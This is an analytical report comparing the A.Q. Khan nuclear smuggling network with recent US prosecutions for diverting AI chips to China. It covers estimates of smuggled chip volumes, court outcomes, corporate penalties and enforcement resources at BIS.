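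A simple calculation shows roughly how long a delay can be worthwhile. Suppose a network would otherwise trade at a steady rate for another 48 months. Arrests today would end a fifth of that trade, while arrests after surveillance would end four-fifths of the trade that remained. Acting today prevents 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 months' worth of trade. Waiting two years prevents 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 months' worth, twice as much. Waiting three years prevents 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 months' worth, the same as acting today.

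The calculation assumes that each month's goods do the same harm. This is roughly true of AI servers, each of which adds a similar amount of computing power, but not of blueprints, because a buyer needs only one copy and arresting people later doesn't undo the transfer. Investigators also have to guess how much they will learn by waiting.

### Dutch suspicions about Khan

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer who worked with Khan in the Netherlands, suspected him of spying and told their employer. In October 1975 the company moved Khan away from sensitive centrifuge work. Nobody arrested him, and two months later he left for Pakistan.

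Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said on Dutch radio in August 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch security service to leave Khan alone so that the Americans could follow him and learn more. By his account, the CIA made a similar request in the 1980s.

The CIA has never publicly confirmed Lubbers's account. He was in a good position to know, but he was speaking 30 years later, and his old ministry had been slow to act against Khan's Dutch suppliers, so his account also shifted some of the blame to Washington. It is also hard to reconcile with the State Department's statement to Britain in March 1978 that it had no information about any Pakistani centrifuge work. Perhaps the CIA had lost track of Khan by then, or had not told the diplomats what it knew.

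If Lubbers was right, an arrest that autumn might have kept Khan's blueprints and his list of nearly 100 suppliers in the Netherlands, although Pakistan's embassy in Belgium had already begun buying parts.

Dutch prosecutors charged Khan over letters in which he had asked former colleagues for secret information. An Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not properly served the summons, and prosecutors did not pursue the case again.

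### The Tinner family

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss vacuum engineer, had supplied Pakistan's enrichment programme for many years, and his sons Urs and Marco joined him in the Libyan business. The CIA reportedly recruited Urs around 2000, and his father and brother later cooperated too. William Broad and David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2008 that the agency had paid the family as much as $10 million. They also reported that the United States had sabotaged vacuum pumps that the network sent to Iran and Libya.

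Urs was therefore probably an informant while he worked at SCOPE, the Malaysian workshop that made Libya's centrifuge casings. The drawings and hard disk he took away would have incriminated a smuggler, but they would also have been useful to the CIA.

The case for waiting is that if officials had arrested one Swiss supplier in 2000, Khan and Tahir could have found another. With informants inside the network, American and British officials learned about the Malaysian factory and the Libyan customer, and could choose to seize a shipment that would embarrass both Libya and Pakistan. They could also damage some of the goods on the way.

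Libya received uranium hexafluoride from the network in 2000 and 2001, and drawings of a nuclear weapon by early 2002. Investigators later found electronic weapon designs on the Tinners' computers, including plans for a more compact bomb than the one in Libya's drawings. They could not establish who else had copies. The journalists Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz argue that the CIA let the network run for far too long.

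Libya never completed an L-2 centrifuge, so the parts that arrived during the delay did not bring it close to a bomb. The network's sale of designs is a stronger argument against waiting. It is unclear when the CIA learned of these sales, but once it did, it had good reason to act quickly.

### What happened to Khan and his associates

Few of the main participants spent long in prison, and most of those who did were awaiting trial.

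| Person | Accusation and court | Result | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | No trial for the sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea | Pardon, February 2004 | House arrest until a court order in February 2009 |
| B.S.A. Tahir | No trial; Malaysia held him under its internal security law | Release in 2008 | About four years |
| Urs Tinner | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme; Swiss Federal Criminal Court, 2012 | 50 months | About four years, before trial |
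| Marco Tinner | Same charge and court | 41 months | More than three years, before trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Same charge and court | 24 months, suspended | No further prison after the verdict |
| Gotthard Lerch, German engineer | Helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme; Stuttgart, 2008 | Five and a half years | Earlier custody counted towards the sentence |
| Gerhard Wisser, German businessman in South Africa | Nuclear export offences; guilty plea, Pretoria, 2007 | 18 years, suspended, and three years' supervision | No prison term after the plea |
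| Daniel Geiges, Swiss engineer in South Africa | Nuclear export offences; guilty plea, Pretoria, 2008 | 13 years, suspended | No prison term after the plea |
| Henk Slebos | Five unlicensed exports; Alkmaar, 2005 | One year, eight months of it suspended | Four months to serve under that sentence |

Prosecutors in Pakistan and Malaysia had few laws they could use. Lin notes that Khan was pardoned in return for helping the authorities uncover the rest of the network. Some observers thought Musharraf could withdraw the pardon if new evidence appeared, but he never did. Pakistan also refused to let foreign investigators question Khan, who could have explained which people had given which orders. Malaysia had no general export control law under which to try Tahir.

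European and South African courts had laws they could apply, but the evidence was scattered across several countries. A prosecutor in Germany might need a shipping record from Dubai, a drawing from Malaysia and a witness in Pakistan to show what a single valve was for. Intelligence agencies held some of the best evidence and did not want to explain how they had got it. Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006 after the judges found that prosecutors had not disclosed all the relevant files. He confessed at his second trial as part of a sentencing agreement.

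Secrecy did the most damage in Switzerland. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered officials to destroy the files that investigators had taken from the Tinners, but it did not announce this until the following May. It said the files contained weapon designs that terrorists or another state might obtain. But officials also shredded business records that contained no designs, and a parliamentary oversight committee later criticised the decision to destroy everything. The government had also refused to let prosecutors pursue the family for working with the CIA.

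Some copies turned up in the federal prosecutors' archive in late 2008, which allowed the case to continue. In 2012 the Tinners admitted the main charges under a shortened procedure, and neither brother had to return to prison. A full trial would have examined the CIA's role in public and might have decided whether smugglers who became informants deserved more credit or less.

A government that wants to be able to prosecute has to decide early which evidence it is willing to show a court. Switzerland could have separated the Tinners' weapon drawings from their invoices and kept the drawings under guard until the trial ended.

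### Watching and seizing in Operation Gatekeeper

In Operation Gatekeeper, the Houston investigation of Alan Hao Hsu and others, officers kept watching after they seized goods. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Fanyue Gong dates the alleged conspiracy from November 2023. CyberScoop reports that investigators seized a shipment of GPU baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the chips, in Atlanta in February 2025. They arrested Hsu that May, according to KEDT (2025), but did not arrest Gong and Benlin Yuan until late November and early December.

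This timetable let investigators see how people reacted to a seizure, as with Yuan's alleged cover story for the detained equipment. Customs officers often hold goods over faulty paperwork, so a smuggler may not realise that a detention is part of a criminal investigation. Investigators can therefore stop a cargo without arresting everybody, at least until the suspects become suspicious.

Bank records helped show that a single shipment could be a small part of a much larger order. A company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hsu's company in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit. The Wire China found in court documents that the deposit was for a $55.6 million order of 300 baseboards, carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to divide the order into three transactions, beginning with 32 baseboards. Each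 baseboard carried eight chips, so officers who intercepted only the first delivery would have stopped 256 chips, about a tenth of the order.

Hsu has pleaded guilty. He has agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence in return, according to Covering Katy News. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case.

### Pleas and charges in the chip cases

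| Defendant | Charge | Position | Maximum sentence or next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu | Smuggling and unlawful exports | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 | 10 years for smuggling, five for the exports; sentencing first set for February 2026 |
| Benlin Yuan | Conspiracy to break export control law | Contesting the charge | 20 years |
| Fanyue Gong | Conspiracy and smuggling | Contesting the charges | 10 years |
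| Four defendants in Tampa | Conspiracy to export GPUs illegally, among other charges | Arrested by November 2025 | 20 years for evading export controls |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Four conspiracies in the Super Micro case | Pleaded guilty, October 2026 | Sentencing on 8 September 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Conspiracy in the Super Micro case | Pleaded not guilty | Due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Conspiracy in the Super Micro case | At large | None |

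Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, AsiaOne reports. His plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. He is under home detention in New York, and two of his bank accounts are frozen, according to EconoTimes.

Prosecutors usually want a cooperating defendant to testify before he is sentenced, because the pending sentence gives him a strong reason to keep the agreement. Liaw is currently due in court four months before Sun's sentencing. Sun could explain who gave him instructions and what Liaw knew, which documents alone may not show. Liaw's lawyers will presumably tell the jury that Sun has lied to the government before and now hopes to shorten his own sentence.

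### Two disputes over evidence

President Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China complicated the case against Yuan and Gong. In December 2025, hours after the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that records of his discussions with both might help show their client was innocent. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors in June 2026 to hand over non-public presidential material.

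American prosecutors must disclose evidence they hold that helps the defence. Hoyt reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the prosecuting branch of government, so prosecutors also had to search the president's statements for relevant policies. Hoyt had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused. The department replied that the communications were privileged and that nobody had licensed these exports when they took place.

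On 15 June Hoyt changed his mind and decided that prosecutors had already met their obligations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He also delayed the trial, which was due to begin that day.

The Justice Department had the better argument on the law. A licence that becomes available in 2026 does not authorise an export made in 2025, and the defendants could hardly have relied on private conversations they did not know about. A jury may still wonder how dangerous the chips can be if the president is willing to sell them. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the department, suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify about which rules applied at the time.

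EconoTimes reports that a court has excluded key evidence in one of the five chip prosecutions, but does not name the case or give the court's reasons. American judges most often exclude evidence when officers obtained it through an unlawful search or improper questioning. Excluding evidence can be especially damaging to the prosecution in a smuggling case, because the goods are legal to own and the proof of a crime may be mainly messages on someone's phone.

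### Proving that a defendant knew

To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on dual-use exports, prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully. American courts generally take this to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. In the Los Angeles case against two people who ran ALX Solutions, the Justice Department alleged that they exported chips "knowingly and willfully". Awareness of a high probability that goods are meant for a restricted end use or user can trigger a catch-all licence requirement, but it does not by itself prove a wilful crime.

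Concealment is often the best evidence of wilfulness. Someone who ships a server to Malaysia with accurate papers can say he thought the buyer would keep it there. That is harder to claim if he invented a brand name for the label or told inspectors not to mention China. The same evidence may prove little about a warehouse worker who changed the labels because the boss asked.

Prosecutors can also choose among statutes. The Justice Department (2025) charged Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, but charged Gong under the general laws on conspiracy and smuggling. The smuggling law still requires proof that the defendant knew the export was illegal. It suits cases about false labels and shipping papers, although its maximum sentence is half that of the Export Control Reform Act.

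Khan's suppliers could also dispute what a part was for, while the argument in a chip case is mostly about where the goods were going and what the seller knew about that.

### Defendants and customers abroad

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, all four people charged in Tampa lived in the United States, so agents could arrest them without extradition. Chang lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. China has none either, and its government would be unlikely to help punish people for supplying Chinese companies.

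American courts mostly try the people at the American end of a trade. They may convict the man who bought the servers and the man who forged the papers, while the customer who ordered and paid for the servers looks for a new broker. Similarly, Pakistan protected Khan by refusing to let foreigners question him.

An indictment still has some effect on a fugitive. Chang risks arrest if he travels to a country that extradites to the United States, and American companies will be wary of doing business with him. Crossing a European border gave Lerch and Urs Tinner little protection, since Switzerland extradited Lerch to Germany and Germany extradited Tinner to Switzerland.

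Local prosecutors can sometimes try suspects who are out of reach of American prosecutors. The Keelung indictment of August 2026 names nine people, and Taiwan can try those who live there without an extradition treaty. In cases like this, the United States may achieve more by sharing bank records and serial numbers with local prosecutors than by waiting for a suspect to travel to a country that would extradite him.

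### Penalties for companies

Companies do not flee as easily, and BIS can impose a civil penalty on one without proving that anyone meant to break the law. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty in the agency's history. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the company had shipped about $126 million worth of machines to a Chinese customer on the Entity List in 2021 and 2022, after first sending them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allowed. Applied Materials must also audit its compliance programme several times and certify the results each year. The employees and senior executives responsible no longer work there.

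The German engineering company Bosch paid a much lower rate. Between 2020 and 2024 it sent about $72.4 million worth of sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without the required licences. Bosch reported the violations itself and cooperated, and in June 2026 it agreed to a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the goods. BIS suspended about $3.6 million of the penalty because Bosch was giving up the same amount in profits under an agreement with the Justice Department.

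The gap between the two rates gives a company a reason to confess. Suppose it discovers that it has shipped $100 million worth of goods illegally. At Bosch's rate, reporting the shipments would cost $50 million. If it keeps quiet and BIS finds out, it might have to pay $200 million. Silence is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. The comparison is rough, because part of Bosch's discount may reflect the many consumer uses of its sensors. Managers who might face criminal charges have a further reason to consider confessing.

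Some companies pay in both civil and criminal proceedings. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accepted a $95 million BIS penalty and agreed with the Justice Department to forfeit another $45 million. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to organisations that build supercomputers for military purposes.

Such penalties have much less effect on a front company. Hsu's company, Hao Global, could face a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But Ganjei described it as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", so the government might collect very little. Investigators have to find the money before it leaves the company's account, or prosecute the owner.

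Super Micro falls between these cases because it has plenty of assets but prosecutors have not charged it. Gerut (2026) reported in August that an investigation led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior executive and director when the alleged sales took place. Because the company commissioned the inquiry into itself, the trial evidence will be a better guide to how much anyone else knew.

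### Paying whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal violations that inspectors might miss for years. Someone had to replace the labels in Gong's warehouses, and freight agents, accountants and sales staff may notice when a customer's story doesn't make sense. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed rewarding people who report export violations with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In the Applied Materials case, the reward would have been between $25 million and $76 million.

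A reward on that scale would make up for a lost career, which is a real risk for somebody who reports an employer. It might also make smugglers distrust one another, because every warehouse worker or broker they added could make more money by calling BIS than by staying silent.

A reward set as a percentage of the fine would be least reliable when the government can collect little from the offender. A percentage of Hao Global's fine, for example, might be worth almost nothing. To reward tips about shell companies, the government would need a common fund, funded by penalties from companies such as Applied Materials. It would also need enough staff to separate good tips from mistaken ones and from attempts to damage a competitor.

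Other objections concern the whistleblowers. Employees might go straight to BIS before their own compliance team has a chance to stop a shipment, although the programme could preserve their reward if they reported internally first. Participants might also profit from a crime they had helped to commit. Barring the organisers would deal with the worst cases, but excluding everyone involved would lose the people who know most. As with Sun, defence lawyers can tell a jury that a witness who expects a large payment has a reason to exaggerate, so an insider's documents and photographs are more useful to prosecutors than an uncorroborated story.

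### Intelligence officers inside BIS

Another proposal is to give BIS its own supply of intelligence. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) argues that the agency mostly receives one-off reports by email or telephone and investigates after the goods have gone. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, would place about ten analysts and other specialists from agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency alongside BIS enforcement staff to trace shell companies and smuggling routes continuously. Agency heads could agree to this without a new law, though BIS would eventually need more secure offices and computers.

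Ten people are few for a trade this large, but they could help BIS choose which of several thousand buyers to examine. Chung also proposes that the government declassify selected findings, such as the routes and company names smugglers favour, so that sellers could recognise them.

Companies may be reluctant to share customer records with BIS if they think spies will read them. Chung suggests keeping companies' compliance reports separate from intelligence work and having inspectors general check the arrangement. Strict separation would reassure companies but stop analysts from comparing secret information with the sales records that might explain it. As a compromise, BIS staff could search the company records for names that the analysts supply.

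Another difficulty, which the Tinner affair suggests, is that intelligence can identify a smuggler without giving prosecutors evidence they can use. An agency may drop a case rather than reveal an informant or an intercepted call in court. Investigators can often avoid this problem by using the intelligence only as a tip and collecting ordinary evidence, such as bank records and warehouse photographs, but they have to start early, before the suspects destroy it.

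Better information also won't help if senior officials do not want to act on it. Chung points out that the Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict them. In December 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS, of helping Nvidia get round the controls. The department denies this, according to International Business Times' *The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts* (2026). Whoever is right, an analyst inside BIS would depend on the department's leaders to list a company or refuse a licence.

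### Signs of deterrence

Prosecution did not deter Slebos. A Dutch court convicted him in 1985 over the oscilloscope he had tried to send to Pakistan, and an appeal court left him with a suspended sentence. He was still supplying Khan's organisation in 2001. The penalty was small compared with the profits of a long business relationship, and he could reasonably expect any later penalty to be small too.

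Exposing Khan's network ended its sales to Libya, but mainly because Libya gave up its programme and Pakistan confined Khan. Pakistan kept buying for itself through other companies, as in the alleged Business World scheme. The light sentences may have encouraged some suppliers, but a state that pays well and protects its buyers would probably have found sellers even if the courts had been harsher.

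The chip cases are too recent to show whether prosecutions deter smuggling, and the early signs are mixed. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. Ten days later, according to the Super Micro indictment, a camera recorded Sun and others moving serial-number stickers between servers before a Commerce Department inspection. News of arrests elsewhere evidently did not persuade them to stop. But the real servers had allegedly been in China for months by then, so confessing would have meant almost certain prosecution, while a successful deception might have ended the inquiry. Arrests are more likely to deter people who have not yet shipped anything.

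People who decide against smuggling do not appear in indictments, so court cases show only the failures of deterrence. A long sentence may deter traders less than the chance of getting caught, which they can judge partly from how many of their competitors are still in business. Established companies have more to lose, and Bosch's decision to report itself is consistent with deterrence, although it came after four years of illegal shipments.

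## Estimating how much gets through and how much that matters

Court cases are also a poor guide to total smuggling. Investigators are more likely to find a network that uses American banks and operates for years than one that makes two shipments and stops. They also find networks late. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips through mobile phone networks, notes that in the Los Angeles cases investigators pieced together the shipments from freight and payment records months or years afterwards. More cases from 2026 will therefore probably emerge, so a low count today would not show that smuggling had fallen.

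### What the dollar figures count

The sums in the best-known cases measure quite different things.

| Case | Figure | What it counts | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | Servers sold to Company-1 | Allegation; one guilty plea |
| Super Micro | $510 million | Servers sent on to China within a few weeks | Allegation; one guilty plea |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | All its imports of Nvidia hardware | Under investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
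| Singapore fraud case | $390 million | Transactions in the case | Allegation |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million | Servers smuggled to China | Allegation |
| Thai case | $170 million | An order that seems to have fallen through | Allegation |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports | Guilty plea |

The largest figures for each case add up to about $8.1 billion, but this total includes the failed Thai order and many servers that have not been diverted. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, cites a count of at least 136,000 GPUs among Megaspeed's imports. Nvidia staff had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

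Even when a smuggling case ends in a guilty plea, the amount delivered can be much smaller than the headline figure suggests. Epoch AI concludes from the Hao Global plea agreement that 1,776 chips probably reached China. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, they would be worth $44 million to $71 million, less than half of the $160 million headline figure.

The price also depends on who is selling. One broker's consignment of about 2,000 chips was worth roughly $50 million at the manufacturer's price but sold for $103 million in China, and a reporter could correctly use either figure.

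Counting chips isn't enough either, because newer models do much more work. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The 400 A100s in the Janford case come to only 126 H100-equivalents. The Earthmade indictment also covers servers with RTX 4090 and 5090 graphics cards, so its $300 million doesn't convert into a specific number of H100s.

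### The CNAS estimate for 2024

The most influential attempt to estimate the whole trade is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper that CNAS published in June 2025. It starts from China's long record of obtaining restricted American technology and its developers' strong preference for American chips. Of 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

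Grunewald and Fist then collected reports from six news outlets. One broker reportedly handled a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s. A Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. Sellers described using foreign shell companies and labelling shipments as tea or toys.

The two researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the paper calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Dealers may advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and several dealers may advertise the same chips.

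Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate a total from this fragmentary evidence. They assigned a range of possible values to each unknown quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders. A computer then drew a value from every range, calculated the total and repeated the process many times. According to CNAS, the model covers two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips from server makers or Nvidia, and send some of them to China.

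The median estimate was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 the same researchers had estimated a 50 per cent chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if China-linked smugglers made a concerted effort, so their median had risen elevenfold. They estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent.

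The range is so wide because the model multiplies uncertain numbers. Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS approach and assumed between 38 and 150 Chinese vendors in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high values gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the evidence rules out little in between. Elsewhere, the CNAS paper argues that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000.

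### Newer estimates

Epoch AI published the most detailed newer estimate in April 2026. It added up the chips that had allegedly left lawful supply chains and separately estimated how many chips Chinese dealers had sold.

The allegations covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose half of the alleged quantity, 141,000 H100-equivalents, really reached China:

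- If investigators and journalists had noticed 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be about 176,000.
- If they had noticed 25 per cent, it would be 564,000.
- If they had noticed 10 per cent, it would be 1.4 million.

Epoch AI's full model gave a median of 530,000 from this side, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate from Chinese dealers was 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000, which Epoch AI estimates was about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

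Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk had extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results as follows, in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the median for both years combined.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
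| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Customs statistics offer a more independent check. In a September 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers would have much more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. If the missing $3.2 billion were all eight-chip servers at the price in the Earthmade order, it would represent about 91,000 chips. However, two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country, and some of the servers may not have needed a US licence.

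Researchers who count only what they can document get far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bought as part of larger contracts, so a search for chip purchases alone could have missed them. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the trade. They are strong evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, some with links to the defence industry, but they can't establish whether the total is nearer 100,000 or a million.

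### Objections to the estimates

Nvidia used to claim that there was "no evidence of chip diversion", which Tom's Hardware contrasts with the healthy black market in China. The guilty pleas of Hsu and Sun, and Huang's own later admission, contradict that claim.

Nvidia has a better argument about scale, which is that building data centres from smuggled products makes little technical or economic sense because it services only authorised ones. A large cluster needs spare parts and expert help, so some smuggled chips may deliver less computing power than their specifications suggest. But Chinese engineers can repair servers too, and Nvidia's checks may not always have kept its staff from working on diverted machines. Epoch AI quotes a press account in which the $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent people to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

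The detection rate is probably the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. It is based partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's article gives two ranges for it, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

Two unproven cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), also account for 89 per cent of the alleged total. To allow for the uncertainty, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Evidence at Liaw's trial could therefore change the estimate considerably.

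The agreement between CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it looks because their estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model and thanked the people behind both earlier estimates for their comments. If dealers exaggerated to the same few journalists, all three estimates would be too high. The customs gap and the court cases make a total of only a few thousand chips very hard to believe, but the evidence does not justify confidence that smuggling supplies a third of China's AI computing power.

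Black-market prices could help narrow the range. Grunewald and Fist found reports that smuggled chips cost little more than legal chips do in the United States and arrived within weeks. That would suggest that supply was plentiful and that smugglers expected to lose few shipments, since a small markup cannot cover many seizures. Epoch AI, however, puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Regular records of what Chinese buyers pay would show whether enforcement was making chips scarcer, even if nobody knew the total number smuggled.

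### What inspectors found after Khan's exposure

Analysts of Khan's network eventually got much better evidence, because Libya opened its sites and records to the IAEA. Inspectors learned that Libya's first complete centrifuges had arrived about three years before the CIA reportedly recruited Urs Tinner.

The intelligence agencies missed a good deal even after they had informants inside the network. At least one container of parts stayed aboard the *BBC China*, and the pipework in South Africa and the Tinners' compact weapon designs came to light only later.

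Inspectors also learned much about Iran that outsiders had not known. In 2003 Iran admitted to the IAEA that it had been working on centrifuges for 18 years, and it later said it had obtained its first drawings in 1987. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment, and samples from Pakistan supported Iran's explanation that most of them had come from second-hand imported parts.

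Outside investigators cannot check Chinese data centres for smuggled servers. Grunewald and Fist contrast this with Russia's use of Western chips, which researchers could study because Ukrainian soldiers captured Russian weapons and took them apart. No one in China has a similar opportunity or motive, and Chinese citizens who helped foreign investigators could face punishment.

### BIS's budget and staff

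BIS has few people to collect better evidence. Its total budget in mid-2025 was $191 million. CNAS estimated from the agency's budget request for that year that about $55 million was for export enforcement. The White House wanted to raise the total to $313 million for 2026.

The Super Micro servers alone cost about 45 times the $55 million enforcement budget. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit, two and a half times that budget, from just three cases reported in the press. These comparisons show that smugglers can afford to spend heavily on front companies and false papers, but they don't show how much smuggling another million dollars of enforcement would prevent.

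BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers among its own staff in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also reportedly kept it from investigating freely inside China. With so few people, BIS could miss a suspicious email or company record because nobody had time to read it in the original language.

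Grunewald and Fist argue that extra funding would largely pay for itself through fines. The $252 million penalty against Applied Materials supports this, since it exceeded the agency's whole budget for 2025. But an agency that depended on fines to justify its budget might neglect shell companies, which can pay very little. More inspectors could be worth funding even if they collected no fines, provided they kept enough chips from forbidden buyers.

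### How much it helps to stop half

The value of stopping half of a shipment depends on what the customer wants to do with it. Analysts measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort of separating isotopes. Published estimates give the L-2, the model Libya ordered, a capacity of about 5 SWU a year. Enriching natural uranium to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade material, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,000 SWU. In a working plant:

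- 10,000 centrifuges could produce enough for 10,000 × 5 ÷ 5,000 = 10 bombs a year.
- 5,000 centrifuges could produce enough for five.
- 1,000 centrifuges could produce enough for one.

Libya might still have built a nuclear arsenal if officers had intercepted half of the centrifuges it ordered, and it might have been able to make one bomb a year even if they had intercepted nine-tenths. The first few bombs would have changed Libya's position far more than the next few. Centrifuges can also run for many years, so a government that gets enough of them once does not need to keep buying at the same rate.

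This calculation assumes the machines are complete. Without rotors, Libya had no working L-2s. Stopping every shipment of one essential part is therefore worth much more than stopping half of every part. Delay also had some value, since Libya gave up its programme before the network could supply what was missing.

AI chips are useful in smaller quantities, and their usefulness grows roughly in proportion to their number. A company with half as many chips can serve about half as many users or run half as many experiments. The chips also lose value as better ones appear. If performance for a given price doubles every two years, four-year-old chips offer a quarter of the performance a competitor can buy today for the same money. A Chinese developer must therefore keep buying new chips to stay competitive, so halving the supply hurts it every year.

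The argument is weaker if the main danger comes from a single model. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips for 100 days to train a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. With 50,000 chips, training would take about 200 days, so stopping half the chips would delay the model by little more than three months. Once the model existed, the developer could copy it at almost no cost.

A deeper cut, to 10,000 chips, would make more difference. Training would take 1,000 days, nearly three years, and most developers would use their chips for something else. But better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If that number halves every year, a developer with a tenth of the chips can reach the same level of ability in 100 days of training after about 3.3 years. Chip controls can therefore delay a determined developer and give others time to prepare, but they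 cannot permanently keep that developer from reaching a fixed level of ability.

How many chips each buyer gets also matters. Epoch AI compares 660,000 H100-equivalents with the holdings of xAI, a leading American developer, at the end of 2025. If Chinese dealers sold them a few hundred at a time, no single buyer could train at anywhere near that scale. Officials who worry most about one dangerous model should concentrate on very large buyers, even if that means missing many small ones. Those who want to slow the Chinese AI industry as a whole have more reason to care about the total.

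### Renting chips abroad

A developer can also get computing power without importing any chips. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Tom's Hardware adds that the engineers' company had previously rented the Malaysian servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. As Singapore tightened its controls, the data centre asked it to register a Malaysian company instead.

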